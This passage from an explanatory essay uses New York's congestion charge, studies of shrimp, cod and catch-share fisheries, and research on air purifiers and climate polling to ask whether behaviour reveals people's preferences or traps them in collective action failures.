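They also estimate the number of trips and then hold it fixed. The socially optimal flow can change a driver's route, but it can't put her on a train, move her trip to ten o'clock or let her work from home. On a single road with no alternative, the price of anarchy would be exactly 1 however bad the jam was. The calculation therefore leaves out the collective action failure facing a commuter who would rather have everyone on buses. Holding trips fixed may also overstate the gain from better routing, because faster roads attract new trips that use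 up some of it.

Even when every travel time is known, the price of anarchy is an unreliable measure of how badly off drivers are. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that it changes with details that don't affect anybody's behaviour. Suppose everyone has to drive for an hour before reaching Pigou's two roads. They will make the same choices and waste the same quarter of an hour on average, but the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 2/1.75, or 1.14.

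The answer also depends on how an analyst compares one person's gains with another's, although identifying a trap doesn't require such comparisons. Shilov and colleagues give an example with two travellers, one who cares more about time and one who cares more about money. A toll makes the equilibrium look less efficient if the analyst adds the two travellers' gains, and more efficient if the analyst multiplies them. If only the worse-off traveller counts, the toll makes no difference. They also tested tolls in a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips. Raising the toll within a certain range greatly improved efficiency when gains were added, but no toll they tried was better than none when only the worst-off traveller counted.

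### Charging drivers to enter

On Pigou's roads, a toll on the second road worth half an hour of a driver's time splits drivers evenly between the two. Drivers on the second road spend half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half, while those on the first spend an hour, so nobody wants to switch. If the toll collector shares the money equally among all drivers, each gets back the equivalent of a quarter of an hour and loses only three quarters of an hour overall. If the money goes elsewhere, every driver still loses the equivalent of an hour, as before the toll.

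A real charge can therefore test whether drivers were trapped, and the change in speed is more informative than the fall in traffic. People who were happy with crowded streets would also drive less if it cost them $9. The change in speed shows how many minutes drivers gain when others stay away. Ana's own choices could never reveal how much she gains when Ben stays off the road.

Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times and a quarter of that at night. Passengers pay $0.75 for a taxi trip and $1.50 for a ride-hailing trip. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme, reported 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, a fall of 11 per cent, according to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*. That figure depends on a baseline the authority built from earlier counts. SparkyData's *Twenty months of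 the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of toll-camera records, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, so traffic had not risen again.

Estimates of speed vary more. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used Google Maps data and a weighted combination of other large American cities to estimate how fast New York traffic would have moved without the charge. They found that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. Other estimates compare speeds only with earlier speeds on the same streets, including one from a planning organisation reported in the Straits Times' *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll*.

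| Measure | Compared with | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on roads in the zone | Estimated speed without the charge | 11% faster | Cook and colleagues |
| Weekday car speeds in the zone, first year | Before the charge | 4% faster | amNewYork |
| Taxi trips starting or ending in the zone, January to October 2025 | Same months of 2024 | 1.4% faster | The Straits Times |
| The city's yellow-taxi indicator | Its own past readings | 6.5 mph, the lowest on record | SparkyData |

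These figures can all be right. If traffic was slowing in American cities generally, New York's streets could be 11 per cent faster than they would otherwise have been but only slightly faster than the year before. The measures also cover different vehicles and hours. The taxi figures still give a reason not to treat the number of vehicles entering the area as a measure of congestion. SparkyData points out that that number has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, while taxis became slower through the 2010s.

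*Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares incidents on either side of 60th Street before and after the charge began, and finds that ambulance travel times fell by 5 to 6 per cent.

Cook and colleagues estimate that the gain in speed was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent afterwards. They think some drivers came back once they learned the roads were faster. If so, the number of trips responds to speed as well as to price, unlike in the Massachusetts study, where demand was fixed. But most of the gain remained, because the charge still applied to anyone who returned.

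So the delays that drivers impose on one another are large enough to measure. This rules out the possibility that drivers are content because other people's cars make no difference to them. It doesn't yet show that they would rather pay the charge and have faster streets.

### Who loses from a charge?

Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone became 3.7 per cent faster and trips out of it 6.2 per cent faster. A driver whose trip used to take an hour each way would save about 5.6 minutes a day. The time saved would be worth the $9 charge only if she valued her time at about $96 an hour or more. Many people who pay the charge must therefore be worse off, unless they benefit from how the MTA spends the money.

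People who stopped driving are probably worse off too, and here their choices are good evidence of it. They could have taken the train before the charge and chose not to. Unless the train has improved since then, they have switched to an option they liked less than driving in traffic.

Many of the people who benefit pay nothing. Trips that stayed outside the zone became 0.4 to 1.9 per cent faster, and Cook and colleagues find that these small gains make up most of the total effect on drivers because there are so many such trips. They also report that the speed gains were spread broadly across richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

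Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme burdens people who drive their own cars much more than taxi and ride-hailing passengers, even though private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. They consider this unfair and ineffective. SparkyData's 2026 counts fit their concern, with 7 per cent fewer cars, pickups and vans entering on weekdays but 2 per cent more taxis and for-hire vehicles.

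Some of the costs may fall on people who don't drive. *A Price to Enter* (2025), a study of the housing market, recommends early help for renters and lower-income households near the edge of the zone, because housing costs can respond to a charge before it starts.

So if the only alternative is the current charge, New York's streets before it were not obviously a trap for every driver. They may have been one if the city could have compensated the drivers who lost out, as with the shared toll on Pigou's roads. The Straits Times reported that the charge was expected to bring in $548 million net in 2025, and the money is going to public transport. A driver who switches to the subway will get some of it back in better trains, but one who lives far from a station may get very little.

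### Did people change their minds or their wants?

Support for congestion charges tends to rise once they are in place. *Congestion Pricing*, by the advocacy group Acadia Center, describes how support rose in Stockholm after the city introduced its charge as a trial in 2006 and residents noticed less congestion and cleaner air. *Essays in the Economics of Transportation* (Yang, 2025) surveys the same people in and around New York before and after the charge began there, and also gives figures for London.

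| City | Charge began | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2003 | About 40% | Nearly 60% a month later |
| Stockholm | 2006 | About 40% | Eventually over 60–70% |
| New York | 2025 | 38% | 41% within a month |

Support in New York rose only slightly, while opposition fell by 8 points, so more people moved from opposition to having no firm view than to support. Kessler (2026) claims that polling "flipped" almost immediately in *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, a newsletter from a group that campaigned for the charge. Yang's respondents had become less hostile, but there was still no majority in favour.

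One explanation is that people always wanted faster streets but didn't believe a charge would create them. Yang tested this by showing some respondents, chosen at random, that the charge had reduced driving times in New York. Support was 9 points higher among those who saw this, though nearly all of them made journeys that the information had nothing to do with. It had the most effect on people who hadn't already known it. A few pictures of travel times are unlikely to have made anyone start wanting faster streets, so the experiment suggests that respondents already wanted them and became more convinced that a charge would work.

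Yang's work on London also suggests that people misjudge the charge's effects in advance. Support before the charge was lower where the predicted benefits were higher. Yang attributes this to drivers who would switch to public transport themselves but underestimate how much traffic would fall when others did the same. Such a driver's opposition is weak evidence that she likes congested streets. New Yorkers misjudged even their own behaviour. Of Yang's respondents, 20 per cent expected to drive after the charge began, but 33 per cent did.

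But the preference itself may also have changed. People often grow attached to the arrangement they live under, which could explain both why they opposed the charge before it began and why they accepted it later. Politics may also have shifted opinion. Empire Report's *The Politics of Congestion Pricing Have Changed* argues that President Trump's attempts to end the scheme turned it into a partisan cause, which would lead some Democrats to defend it regardless of its effect on traffic. Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because Yang found that opposition fell by 7 points among Republicans too.

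It would help to ask people before a charge starts whether they'd support it if it made streets 10 per cent faster. Anyone who says yes, and supports the charge once it works, hasn't changed what they want. Someone who says no and later supports it probably has, or at least didn't know what they wanted when asked.

Support is also an imperfect measure of who gained. In a poll published by the Partnership for New York City, which backs the charge, 57 per cent of Manhattan residents were in favour in early 2025, compared with 37 per cent of voters across the city. That gap looks like self-interest, since people who live in the zone get faster streets and can often avoid paying. But when Yang looked at changes in opinion, people whose own commutes had become faster noticed the improvement and were no more likely than others to become supporters. They seem to have judged whether the charge worked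 for the city. A learner would therefore also be wrong to infer from a person's support that she preferred her new commute to her old one.

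## What does overfishing reveal about fishers?

Researchers can time cars on a road, but they can't see how many fish a boat leaves behind. They also have to consider the future, because a fish that nobody catches today can grow and breed. The Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in a 2025 review that 35.5 per cent of the world's marine fish stocks were overfished, meaning too small to produce the largest catch they could sustain. That definition concerns only the fish, so we can't infer from the figure whether the people who fish these stocks would rather have more fish in the water.

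### Impatience or insecurity

One explanation for a depleted stock is that fishers care little about the future. Suppose a fish would sell for 10 today and 15 next year, once it has grown. A sole owner of the fishery would catch it today only if she discounted next year's income by more than a third. A learner that treats all the fishers as one decision-maker will infer that they are this impatient.

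Now suppose that twenty equally skilled fishers share the fishery, and that one of them will certainly catch the fish next year if it survives this year. A fisher who spares it has a one in twenty chance of catching it next year, so sparing it is worth 0.75 to him on average, while catching it today is worth 10. Even if he valued next year's income as much as this year's, he would spare the fish only if it were going to be worth more than 200 next year. His choice to catch it today therefore reveals almost nothing about his patience. All twenty would gain from an enforceable agreement to wait.

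Impatience is a more plausible explanation for animals that breed slowly. If a whale population grows by 3 per cent a year and money in the bank earns 5 per cent, even a sole owner might do better to kill the whales and bank the proceeds. In *Navigating the Commons*, Yun (2025) studied the American whaling industry from 1804 to 1909, when nobody regulated it. Between 1820 and 1850, the whale stock fell by 14 per cent and the fleet's capacity grew by 545 per cent. By Yun's rough calculation, the smaller stock made each firm about 54 per cent less productive, and crowding reduced its catch by about 11 per cent. A sole owner would have taken this damage into account, but might still have run down the stock somewhat, depending on what else she could do with the money.

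### Six years of shrimp trips

Impatience is a much less plausible explanation when a fisher can gain by waiting a few weeks. Suppose shrimp become 10 per cent more valuable in a month. A sole owner who preferred to catch them now would have to be impatient enough to choose 1 dollar today over 3 dollars in a year.

In *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, Huang and Smith (2014) studied shrimp fishers in North Carolina, using six years of records from the state's fisheries agency. According to UConn Today's *Fisheries Management Study Casts Aside Conventional Wisdom*, they knew when every vessel went out, what it caught, what equipment it used and what price it got. They also had data on daily weather, weekly fuel prices and fishery closures.

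The researchers modelled the fishery as a dynamic game, in which today's decisions affect the choices everyone faces later. A fisher decides whether to go out, knowing that other people's trips will leave fewer shrimp for him. Nobody observes the stock directly, so the researchers had to infer it. Yun notes that they simplified the problem by assuming that fishers affect one another only through the total number of vessels fishing, and that no new fishers enter.

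Huang had described the method in an earlier version of the study, part of a dissertation, *Three Essays on Analyses of Marine Resources Management with Micro-data* (Huang, 2009). It uses a simulation-based conditional choice probability estimator. Estimators of this kind generally work in four steps:

1. Use the records to estimate how likely a fisher is to go out in different conditions, such as calm weather and high shrimp prices.
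2. Use those probabilities to simulate many possible seasons, some in which he goes out today and some in which he stays in port.
3. Guess the profit parameters, such as how much a rough sea adds to the cost of a trip. Calculate what going out and staying in would each be worth to him.
4. Adjust the guess until it makes the choices in the records as likely as possible.

This is very similar to inverse reinforcement learning with a strategic model, and it has the same weakness, because anything that makes fishers go out more often looks like profit. If some of them enjoy being at sea, the method will underestimate what a trip costs them. Researchers also usually choose the discount rate themselves, since choices rarely reveal it separately from profits. The models can therefore show that patient fishers would overfish, but not that the actual fishers were patient.

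### The cost of fishing too early

Using the profit parameters, Huang and Smith calculated how many vessels should go out at each point in the season to make the fishery as profitable as possible. They found that, early in the season, fishers responded to one another by fishing more than the calculated level.

In the 2009 version, Huang put the loss at 17.39 per cent of the fishery's annual revenue, or 31.4 per cent of the rent before deducting the cost of capital. After the 2014 paper came out, Smith told Duke Today (2014) that better management could raise revenue by 20 per cent in some cases, and profits by up to 49 per cent on average "under perfect conditions". If Huang's 31.4 per cent is a share of the rent under the best management, recovering it would raise the actual rent by about 46 per cent, close to Smith's 49 per cent. Seasonal closures, the traditional remedy, had added only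 2 per cent to revenue, according to UConn Today.

Huang and Smith also found that congestion partly offsets the damage. When too many boats go out at once, each catches less that day. Fishers respond by going out less, so more shrimp survive to grow larger and fetch higher prices later in the season. A fisher who stays in port in a crowded June may look as if he is saving shrimp for August when he is only avoiding the crowd. A manager who relieved the crowding without limiting trips could make the early overfishing worse.

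These estimates compare total profits, so they don't show that every fisher would prefer the best plan. A fisher who had to stay in port during the most profitable weeks could be worse off. The plan in Huang's 2009 version gave vessels permits for particular times and let owners sell the permits, which would allow those who fished more to compensate those who fished less.

### What if the fishers were already cooperating?

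Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-parametric tests of behavior in the commons*, object that Huang and Smith assumed that fishers were playing a Nash equilibrium and never tested it. (Smith is one of the colleagues.)

The assumption determines what costs a researcher infers. In the made-up fishery that illustrated Gordon's model, 300 boats catch 300 in total, but the last boat adds only 0.25. If the owners act separately, a boat must cost as much as the average catch, 1, and nobody makes a profit. If the owners cooperate, they stop adding boats when the last one adds only as much as it costs, so a boat must cost 0.25. The fleet then makes a profit of 225, the most it could make. The same 300 boats could therefore result from a collective action failure or from good management, and a researcher could tell which by finding out what it costs to run a boat.

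Banzhaf and colleagues didn't have to know the costs. They asked whether there were any costs at all under which the fishers' behaviour would fit the commons model. In this model, a boat's share of the fleet's revenue equals its share of the fleet's effort, which one can measure in days. Each owner chooses the effort that maximises his own profit, given what the others do. If q is his effort and Q is the whole fleet's, he stops when

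(q/Q) × (what one more day adds to the fleet's revenue) + (1 − q/Q) × (the fleet's average revenue per day) = his marginal cost

where his marginal cost is what one more day costs him. A sole owner has q/Q = 1, so she considers only what the extra day adds to the total. An owner with a tiny share considers almost nothing but the average, as in Gordon's model.

The formula leads to two restrictions:

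- In any given year, the gap between average revenue per day and a boat's marginal cost must be proportional to the boat's effort. A boat that fishes twice as many days bears twice as much of the fall in average revenue that an extra day causes, so it stops when the gap is twice as large.
- A boat's marginal cost can't be lower in a year when it fishes more, because the model assumes that each further day costs at least as much as the last.

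Banzhaf and colleagues give an example of behaviour that breaks them. Two boats share a fishery for two years.

| | First boat's effort | Second boat's effort | Total revenue | Average revenue per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Year 2 | 70 | 60 | 350 | 2.69 |

In year 2, the first boat's marginal cost can't be below zero, so the gap between average revenue and its marginal cost is at most 2.69. The second boat fished six sevenths as much, so its gap is at most 2.31 and its marginal cost is at least 0.38. In year 1, the second boat's marginal cost can't have been above the average revenue of 0.33. But it fished more that year, so its marginal cost should have been at least as high as in year 2. No costs satisfy all these conditions, so these owners weren't playing the commons game.

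With data on more boats and years, a computer can check the restrictions by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Unlike Carvajal's test of Nash equilibrium, this is a test that real data can fail, because it assumes that owners want profit and share revenue in proportion to effort.

A group of fishers that passes the test may still be content. The test's restrictions allow for a fishery in which an extra day adds as much to the fleet's revenue as the average day, so no boat reduces another's revenue. Banzhaf and colleagues don't discuss this case. The test also takes each year's fish stock as given, so it can't show whether fishers would like to leave more fish for next year.

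### Norway's coastal fleet

Banzhaf and colleagues applied the test to Norwegian boats that catch cod, haddock and saithe. Their data came from annual government surveys between 1998 and 2007 and covered 1,127 vessels. At first the boats shared a fleet-wide quota. Each boat also had its own limit, but these limits added up to much more than the fleet's quota, so owners still had reason to compete for a larger share. In 2003, the government divided the quota between groups of boats by length. In 2004, it gave boats of 15 metres or more individual quotas that guaranteed their share, while smaller boats went on competing.

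The researchers repeatedly drew small sets of boats and years and counted how many failed the test. They also measured how much the boats' marginal costs would have to change to make the behaviour fit. The table gives the average change, scaled for the number of restrictions, with effort measured by operating days.

| Boats | 1998–2002 | 2003–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 metres | 0.030% | 0.056% |
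| 15 metres or longer | 0.036% | 0.185% |

Larger boats moved further from the commons model after the reform than smaller ones did. The difference was statistically significant for three of the four measures of effort the researchers tried.

The failure rates are harder to interpret. Among sets of ten boats over four years, the rate rose from 40 to 53 per cent for large boats and fell from 30 to 16 per cent for small ones. So about half of the difference between these changes came from small boats behaving more as the model predicts, although the other measure suggests they moved away from its predictions. Almost every set of fifty boats over three years failed even before the reform.

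An earlier version, *Non-Parametric Tests of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Banzhaf, Liu and colleagues, 2019), presented the evidence as rejecting the commons model. The published paper puts more weight on the change after the reform. This emphasis seems safer, because the model often failed but only by very small amounts. The exact test also assumes that a boat's costs follow the same pattern every year, but the surveyed boats' average fuel spending more than doubled between 2002 and 2006.

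The researchers also had no observation for 79.3 per cent of the possible combinations of boat and year, which makes the test easier to pass. When they allowed for errors of up to 10 per cent in total revenue, every set passed.

### Giving fishers a guaranteed share

Rules like Norway's offer another way to test the impatience explanation. A catch share programme sets a total catch for the fishery and divides it in advance among fishers or groups of fishers. Under the older system, managers close the season once the whole fleet has caught the total, so a fisher who waits may get nothing. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Smith, Birkenbach and Kaczan say that this industry-wide limit can leave fish for the future but doesn't stop the race to catch them, and can make it worse.

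Suppose the boats in a fishery land most of their catch in the first few weeks of the season, and each owner is then guaranteed a share of the catch. If the owners are impatient, the guarantee shouldn't slow them down, since they'll still want their money as soon as possible. If they were only racing one another, they can now wait for better weather or higher prices.

*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that hadn't, and compared how the timing of their catches changed. This helps to rule out causes that affected both, such as a general change in demand for fish. On average, fishers with catch shares took about one month longer to land 80 per cent of the catch (Birkenbach, *New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”*).

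This is good evidence that the earlier hurry wasn't simply impatience. Similarly, a learner that watched fishers race out in bad weather might conclude that they cared little about their own safety, when staying in port would have meant losing part of their catch.

But some seasons became shorter. *More Value From the Same Fish* (Birkenbach, 2018) reports that in New England the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened. Birkenbach and colleagues noticed that the shorter seasons tended to be for cheaper fish in places where boats catch several species. Fishers may have hurried to catch these to leave more time for the valuable ones.

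Shrimp could be another exception. According to UConn Today, Huang and Smith found that annual catch limits for individual fishers sometimes set off a race early in the season. A quota entitles a fisher to an amount of shrimp, but others can still catch the particular shrimp he leaves to grow. So a season that stays short under catch shares isn't proof of impatience either.

The 39 fisheries also provide little evidence about whether fishers want larger stocks, because managers set the total catch under both systems and the study measured only how quickly boats landed it. A slower season also doesn't prove that everyone preferred the new rules. Some people oppose catch shares even though they would receive quotas, and critics say the programmes concentrate quotas among corporations at the expense of small operators. Birkenbach mentions that the industry consolidated in New England. If the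 owners most inclined to hurry sold their businesses, the season could have lengthened without anybody changing their behaviour.

### Quotas have prices

Once fishers have tradable quotas, a learner has to account for the quotas' value. Suppose a boat owner could catch 1,000 worth of cod on a trip that costs 500 in fuel and labour, or could lease out the quota the trip would use for 600. He stays in port, because fishing would leave him 100 worse off than leasing. A learner that ignores the quota price will infer that the trip would have cost him more than 1,000, or that he dislikes fishing.

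Reimer, Abbott and Haynie (2022), in *Structural behavioral models for rights-based fisheries*, say that most models of commercial fishing make this omission. They simulated a fishery with tradable quotas and found that the omission biased estimates of what drove fishers' choices. Adding detailed quota prices removed the bias, while yearly averages removed only some of it because prices change during the season. Detailed prices are rarely available, so their method infers them from supply and demand. By one estimate they cite, about a fifth of the world's catch comes from fisheries with individual tradable quotas, so the mistake is likely to matter in many real fisheries.

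### Fisheries that people govern themselves

Fishers can also make their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom criticised Hardin for ignoring this possibility. One of her cases is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began to list the fishing spots each September and assign them by lot. Each fisher then moves to the next spot every day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones.

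The fishers at Alanya cared enough about where they fished to fight over it, and later to agree on a rota. A learner that assumes each fisher goes wherever he expects to do best would see them accept poor spots without trying to beat others to the good ones, and would wrongly conclude that they don't much mind where they fish.

Laboratory experiments support Ostrom's argument. Banzhaf and colleagues summarise them in the 2019 version of their paper: people who share a resource tend to overuse it when they decide anonymously and can't communicate, but they can avoid this if they are able to talk or set up rules. These experiments are particularly useful for separating traps from preferences because the experimenter sets the payments. If the payments stay the same and people use less of the resource once they can talk, they probably didn't want to overuse it before. (Talking may also make them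 care more about one another, so the evidence isn't conclusive.)

Banzhaf and colleagues nevertheless think that many major shared resources, perhaps most, don't fit Ostrom's picture of effective self-government. Assuming that fishers always cooperate would be just as wrong as assuming that they never do. In the made-up fishery with 300 boats, suppose a boat really costs 0.25 to run and the owners are cooperating. An adviser who assumes that they aren't will infer a cost of 1 and recommend cutting the fleet to 100 boats, which would reduce its earnings from 225 to 175. If a boat costs 1 and the owners aren't cooperating, an adviser who assumes that they are will leave the fleet as it is, earning nothing when it could earn 100.

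## What does polluted air reveal about the value of clean air?

Fishers sell their catch, so researchers can at least study prices and quantities caught. Nobody sells clean outdoor air, so researchers have to find out what it is worth to people in some other way.

In *Envirodevonomics*, Greenstone and Jack (2015) ask why environmental quality is so poor in developing countries. In the figures they use, each cubic metre of air contained 198 micrograms of PM10 (inhalable particles up to ten micrometres across) in Indian cities, compared with 18 in American cities. Pollution on this scale makes people ill and shortens their lives. Yet the few studies of what people will give up for a cleaner environment suggest they will give up very little.

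In one of these studies, Kremer and colleagues (2011) found that protecting springs in western Kenya from contamination reduced diarrhoea among children by a quarter. They observed how much further families would walk to reach cleaner water, and used local wages to value the extra time at about $11 a year. This implies that the families valued a life at $860, when the usual American figure is $8.6 million. A learner that took this number at face value would conclude that Kenyan parents care very little whether their children survive.

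### Poverty, cost, politics and missing markets

Greenstone and Jack offer four explanations, and the simplest is poverty. What someone will pay for cleaner air depends on how much good it would do her, divided by how much good a dollar spent on something else would do her. Suppose an extra dollar matters a hundred times more to a person who earns $500 a year than to one who earns $50,000. If cleaner air would do both of them the same good, the poorer person will pay a hundredth as much for it, even if she cares about her lungs just as much.

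Poverty can also mean that a city's dirty air isn't a collective action failure. Suppose a city of a million equally poor people could fit filters to its power station for $1 million a year. If the cleaner air is worth $2 a year to each of them, they would all gain by paying a dollar each, though nobody would buy the filters alone. If it is worth only 50 cents to each, paying for the filters would leave them worse off, even if they all hate the smoke.

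The evidence on what happens when poor people get richer is mixed. A programme in India gave extra resources to randomly chosen households, which then used much more energy but not much cleaner energy. Cash transfers in Mexico increased deforestation because families bought more beef and other goods that take a lot of land to produce. Greenstone and Jack point out that such results don't show that people place a low value on the environment. A family that buys more beef bears almost none of the damage to the forest.

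The second explanation is that cleaning the air costs too much, especially where governments are weak. Mexico City restricted driving according to cars' number plates, but pollution didn't fall, presumably because people bought second cars with different plates. The scheme cost more than $300 million a year.

Third, officials may not do what most people want. In Indonesia, illegal logging increases in years when oil revenues are low, which suggests that officials treat the forests as another source of income.

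Finally, people may not know what they're breathing or drinking, or may be unable to act on their preferences. When researchers told households in Delhi that their tap water was dirty, those households became 11 percentage points more likely to buy equipment to treat it. In Bangladesh, people were willing to pay more for a water filter when they could buy it on credit.

Greenstone and Jack discuss the collective action failure separately because polluters in rich and poor countries alike impose most of the harm on other people. The failure alone therefore can't explain why poor countries are dirtier, though it can explain why rich and poor countries both have dirtier air than their residents would choose together.

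| Cause of dirty air | Kind of cause | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| People are poor and have more urgent needs | Preference, under a tight budget | Higher incomes, perhaps slowly |
| Cleaning up is expensive | Constraint | Cheaper technology, better administration |
| Officials have other aims | Failure of government, often with a conflict of interests | Different incentives for officials |
| People lack information, credit or secure property | Constraint that hides preferences | Information, loans, land titles |
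| Most of the harm falls on others | Collective action failure | A tax or an enforceable limit |

Several of these causes can operate in the same city, so a learner that considers only preferences and collective action traps will make mistakes even if it models the strategic interaction perfectly. It might conclude that residents don't want smoke, attribute the smoke to a trap, and recommend banning a cheap fuel when residents can't afford any other.

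### Air that the buyer keeps

A household that runs an air purifier keeps nearly all the benefit, whereas nearly all the benefit of giving up a dirty fuel goes to other people. Buying a purifier is therefore evidence of how much the household values clean air, whatever its neighbours do. If one of the 100 households in the smoky town paid 50 for a purifier that removed all the smoke from its home, that would imply that each chimney did it at least 0.5 of harm, enough to show that the town was trapped.

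In *Willingness to Pay for Clean Air*, Ito and Zhang (2018) applied this idea to 80 Chinese cities, using sales records from 2006 to 2014 for 690 models of air purifier. Some models had a HEPA filter, which removes more than 99 per cent of fine particles. The others removed odours and fumes but not particles, so people who wanted to avoid particles had a reason to choose HEPA.

A simple comparison of sales in clean and dirty cities could mislead, because dirty cities may also be richer or different in some other way. Ito and Zhang dealt with this in four steps:

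1. Find a difference in pollution that the residents didn't choose. In 1958, the Chinese government decided to provide coal-fired central heating to cities north of a line along the Huai River and the Qinling Mountains, but not to cities south of it. Cities just north of the line had about 24 micrograms more PM10 per cubic metre than those just south of it, where the average was 92.
2. Compare purchases on the two sides. HEPA models made up about 60 per cent of purifiers sold just south of the line and over 70 per cent just north of it.
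3. Measure how buyers respond to prices. Shops may charge more where demand is strong, so the researchers used price differences that came from transport costs. Moving a purifier 500 miles further from its factory or port added about $46 to its price.
4. Divide the response to pollution by the response to price.

Their main model is the same as Boltzmann-rational choice. A purifier's value to a household is a × (particles removed) − b × (price), plus terms for the product's other features and for the city. The household's willingness to pay to remove one unit of particles is a/b. If buyers made more mistakes, a and b would shrink in the same proportion, so a/b would stay the same.

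At the river, sales of HEPA purifiers rose by about half relative to other purifiers. Ito and Zhang's estimates imply that cutting the price of HEPA models by about $163 would have had the same effect. Spread over a purifier's five-year life and 24.4 micrograms, that comes to $1.34 a year for each microgram. The average household would therefore pay about $32.7 a year to remove the pollution caused by the heating policy. The published version, *Willingness to pay for clean air* (2020), gives the same two annual figures.

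Ito and Zhang also calculated the value of a year of life that this implies, assuming households knew how dangerous the particles were. They got $1,591, or 19 per cent of an average annual income. The figure for the Kenyan springs is $24, about 5 per cent of a household's annual income. The Chinese value is about 66 times the Kenyan one, but the incomes differ by a factor of only about 17, so income may explain much of the gap but probably not all.

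The assumption that households knew the danger is doubtful. Chinese newspapers rarely discussed air pollution until January 2013, when the American embassy in Beijing reported a reading of 755 on a scale that was supposed to end at 500. Headlines mentioning air pollution rose from an average of 158 a year to 1,327 in 2013. Ito and Zhang estimate that households were willing to pay $0.53 a year to remove a microgram before the coverage and $1.44 after it. Adjusting for rising salaries made little difference. Other things may have changed too, but people had probably always wanted healthy lungs and then learned what the air was doing to them. A learner with only the earlier sales data would have estimated the value of clean air at little more than a third of the later figure.

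### What purifier sales leave out

Ito and Zhang regard their estimate as a lower bound. They assumed that the air in a home without a purifier is as dirty as the air outside, but a study in Beijing found that indoor levels of fine particles were about 67 per cent of outdoor levels. If purifiers had less to remove, buyers must have valued the removal of each microgram more highly. People can also protect themselves in other ways, such as by sealing their windows.

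Purifier sales also don't directly measure how much people value clean outdoor air. A parent might pay a good deal for her child to walk to school without breathing smoke, or for her elderly neighbour to stay healthy, but a purifier in her living room provides neither. And protecting oneself can make the air worse for everyone else. Greenstone and Jack give the example of air conditioning, which uses energy and adds to emissions. Purifiers use electricity too, and in 2015 China generated 72 per cent of its electricity from coal.

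The estimate is still useful for judging measures that no household could buy for itself. Households north of the river paid for heating by floor area and couldn't control how much they received, so they couldn't save money by using less. From 2005, seven cities tried metering heat and charging households for what they used, which the World Bank estimated reduced coal use by 18.7 per cent. The amount of smoke from heating was therefore poor evidence of how warm people wanted to be, and even poorer evidence of how they felt about the smoke.

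In their 2018 manuscript, Ito and Zhang value the cleaner air at about $121 million a year across the seven cities, against a cost of $2.25 million. A later summary by Zhang and Ito, *Helping policymakers draw a line between economic growth and environmental protection*, gives much smaller amounts, about 12 million yuan of benefit and 86,000 yuan of cost per city per year. In both, the benefit is more than fifty times the cost. If the households shared the cost, nearly all of them could gain from the change, though a single household with a meter would have made almost no difference to its own air.

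In the manuscript, Ito and Zhang reach a different conclusion about replacing a tenth of China's coal power with wind. They valued the reduction in PM10 at $17.9 per megawatt-hour of electricity and judged that the extra cost of wind was higher than that at the time. They left out other pollutants and expected wind to become cheaper. So the same people may be breathing some smog that results from a collective failure and some that remains because it is expensive to remove.

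### Asking people about the climate

Nobody can buy a device that gives their household a stable climate, so Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, asked people directly. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll spoke to 129,902 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, by telephone or face to face. They asked whether each person would give up 1 per cent of their household income every month to "fight global warming". Those who said no were then asked whether they would contribute a smaller amount.

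Across the world, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to fight global warming, another 6 per cent would give less, and 26 per cent would give nothing (figures are rounded). 89 per cent said their national government should do more. These answers suggest that people care about carbon dioxide, even though a learner might infer from rising emissions that they don't.

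People in poorer countries were more willing to contribute. The average share who said yes was 78 per cent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest fifth. This is consistent with the finding that richer Chinese households pay more for clean air, because 1 per cent of a small income is little money. It also suggests that measuring concern in dollars understates how much poor people care.

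### People misread one another

The interviewers also asked people to guess how many out of 100 others in their country would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43, but the true figure was 69, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Sparkman and colleagues (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, found a similar gap in the United States, where people thought that 43 per cent of Americans worried about climate change, but 66 per cent did. Frantz (2022), in *To create serious movement on climate change, we must dispel the myth of indifference*, contrasts this widespread concern with the country's slow progress.

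People can, it seems, make the same mistake about one another as a learner makes about them. Someone who sees her neighbours drive everywhere and fly on holiday may conclude that they don't care about the climate, and they may conclude the same about her. Andre and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly attribute slow progress to a lack of support, but they didn't test this. They also mention media attention to sceptics and campaigns by interest groups. Some of the gap may come from how people guess percentages. Many of the Americans' guesses were close to 25 or 50, and people generally underestimate large shares of anything.

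If people contribute only when they expect others to, these low guesses could help keep emissions high, as in Ana and Ben's assurance game. Andre and colleagues found that people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute for each percentage point by which their guess about others was higher. But willingness to contribute could also affect the guesses, because people who are willing to pay may assume that others are like them.

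Telling people what others actually think has had little effect so far. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the actual figures made them at most slightly more willing to express their own views, and otherwise changed little. But Geiger and colleagues told them how many others believed that humans cause climate change, not how many would pay to slow it, so the result doesn't rule out that people hold back because they expect others to contribute little.

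### Is it too easy to say yes?

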